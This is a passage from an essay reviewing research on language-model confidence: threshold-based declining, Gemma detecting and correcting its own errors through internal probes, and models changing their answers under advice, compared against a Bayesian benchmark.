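Size may explain some of the difference between these findings and those of the four-phase study, in which Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek had between 27 and 671 billion parameters. Moon describes a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did decline more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent would have scored better by declining every question. So the larger models seem to respond to a threshold in the right direction without following it closely.

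None of the models in the four-phase study is among the strongest of 2026, and they had to reply without reasoning in writing. These limits might matter, since Potash found the probabilities of current frontier models to be very coherent. A model that can reason in writing could follow a threshold by working it out: "I am about 70 per cent sure, the threshold is 80, so I should decline." That would be impressive compliance, but the 70 per cent might be a belief about its chances, of the sort Holton accepts, and need not come from a strength of belief, so researchers would have to check where the figure came from.

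### Catching its own mistakes

A person who isn't confident in an answer may go back and correct it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for this in Gemma. They had it answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate each answer. Then they showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

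Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. On the second attempt, it changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27 per cent of those it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers were right.

Gemma's earlier ratings predicted which mistakes it would catch much better than token probabilities did. Among wrong answers only, the ratings separated those it rejected from those it accepted with an AUROC of 0.74, while token probabilities were no better than chance, at 0.48. A probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.96. Gemma processed that line break before it read the request to check the answer, so much of its verdict seems to have been determined before it was asked.

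These findings support a second-order account of Gemma's confidence. The researchers argue that a first-order system could never find its own answer wrong, because that answer is by definition the most probable one. That claim is a little too strong. If "Fincher" has a probability of 0.3 and fifty other directors share the rest, a first-order system could judge that "Fincher" is probably wrong, even though it couldn't name a more probable director. The comparison among wrong answers is more convincing, because token probabilities should have helped there if Gemma's verdicts depended on them.

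The line break also contained some information that was missing from Gemma's ratings. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, neither its ratings nor its token probabilities predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. It did much better, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86, when Gemma was correcting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied. Gemma may therefore have some sense of whether it could find a better answer, which is different from confidence in the answer it has.

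To test whether the line break affects the verdict, the researchers garbled the answer in the prompt, which removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74 per cent of that ability. Replacing only the line break with an average, with the answer left intact, changed nothing, apparently because the last token of the answer held much the same information. So the line break can support Gemma's verdicts but isn't essential to them.

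This gives Gemma's evaluation a wider role, since the same position affects both its ratings and its verdicts. It doesn't show that a single degree of confidence affects both, because restoring the line break restores everything stored there. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is also itself a report. The second answer is closer to an action, but the evidence connecting it to the line break is correlational. A stronger test would be to add the confidence vector at the line break and see whether Gemma kept more of its answers, including wrong ones.

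### Changing its mind

A model's confidence should also affect how it responds to advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave the models advice from a fictitious second model, along with its supposed accuracy. Sometimes they let the models see their first answer, and sometimes they replaced it with "xx".

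In the main experiments, Gemma 3 12B switched to the other latitude 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* cites this work as evidence that a model's initial confidence predicts whether it will change its mind. But seeing "My answer is b" is not evidence about a city's latitude, so the visible answer should have made little difference if Gemma's decisions depended only on how likely each latitude was.

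Part of the difference may come from the random sampling of Gemma's answers. A second attempt could differ by chance when the first answer was hidden, but Gemma could copy a visible answer. However, the researchers also found that a visible answer raised Gemma's token confidence in that answer, which random sampling alone wouldn't do.

Advice had too much influence in one direction. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in b, and an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time recommends a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

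$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. If the adviser had recommended b, its confidence should have risen to about 0.90. The models gave far too much weight to advice against their answer compared with advice in favour of it. Whatever quantity guides these decisions, it varies by degrees and affects what the models do, but it responds to having given an answer and to being contradicted as well as to how likely the answer is.
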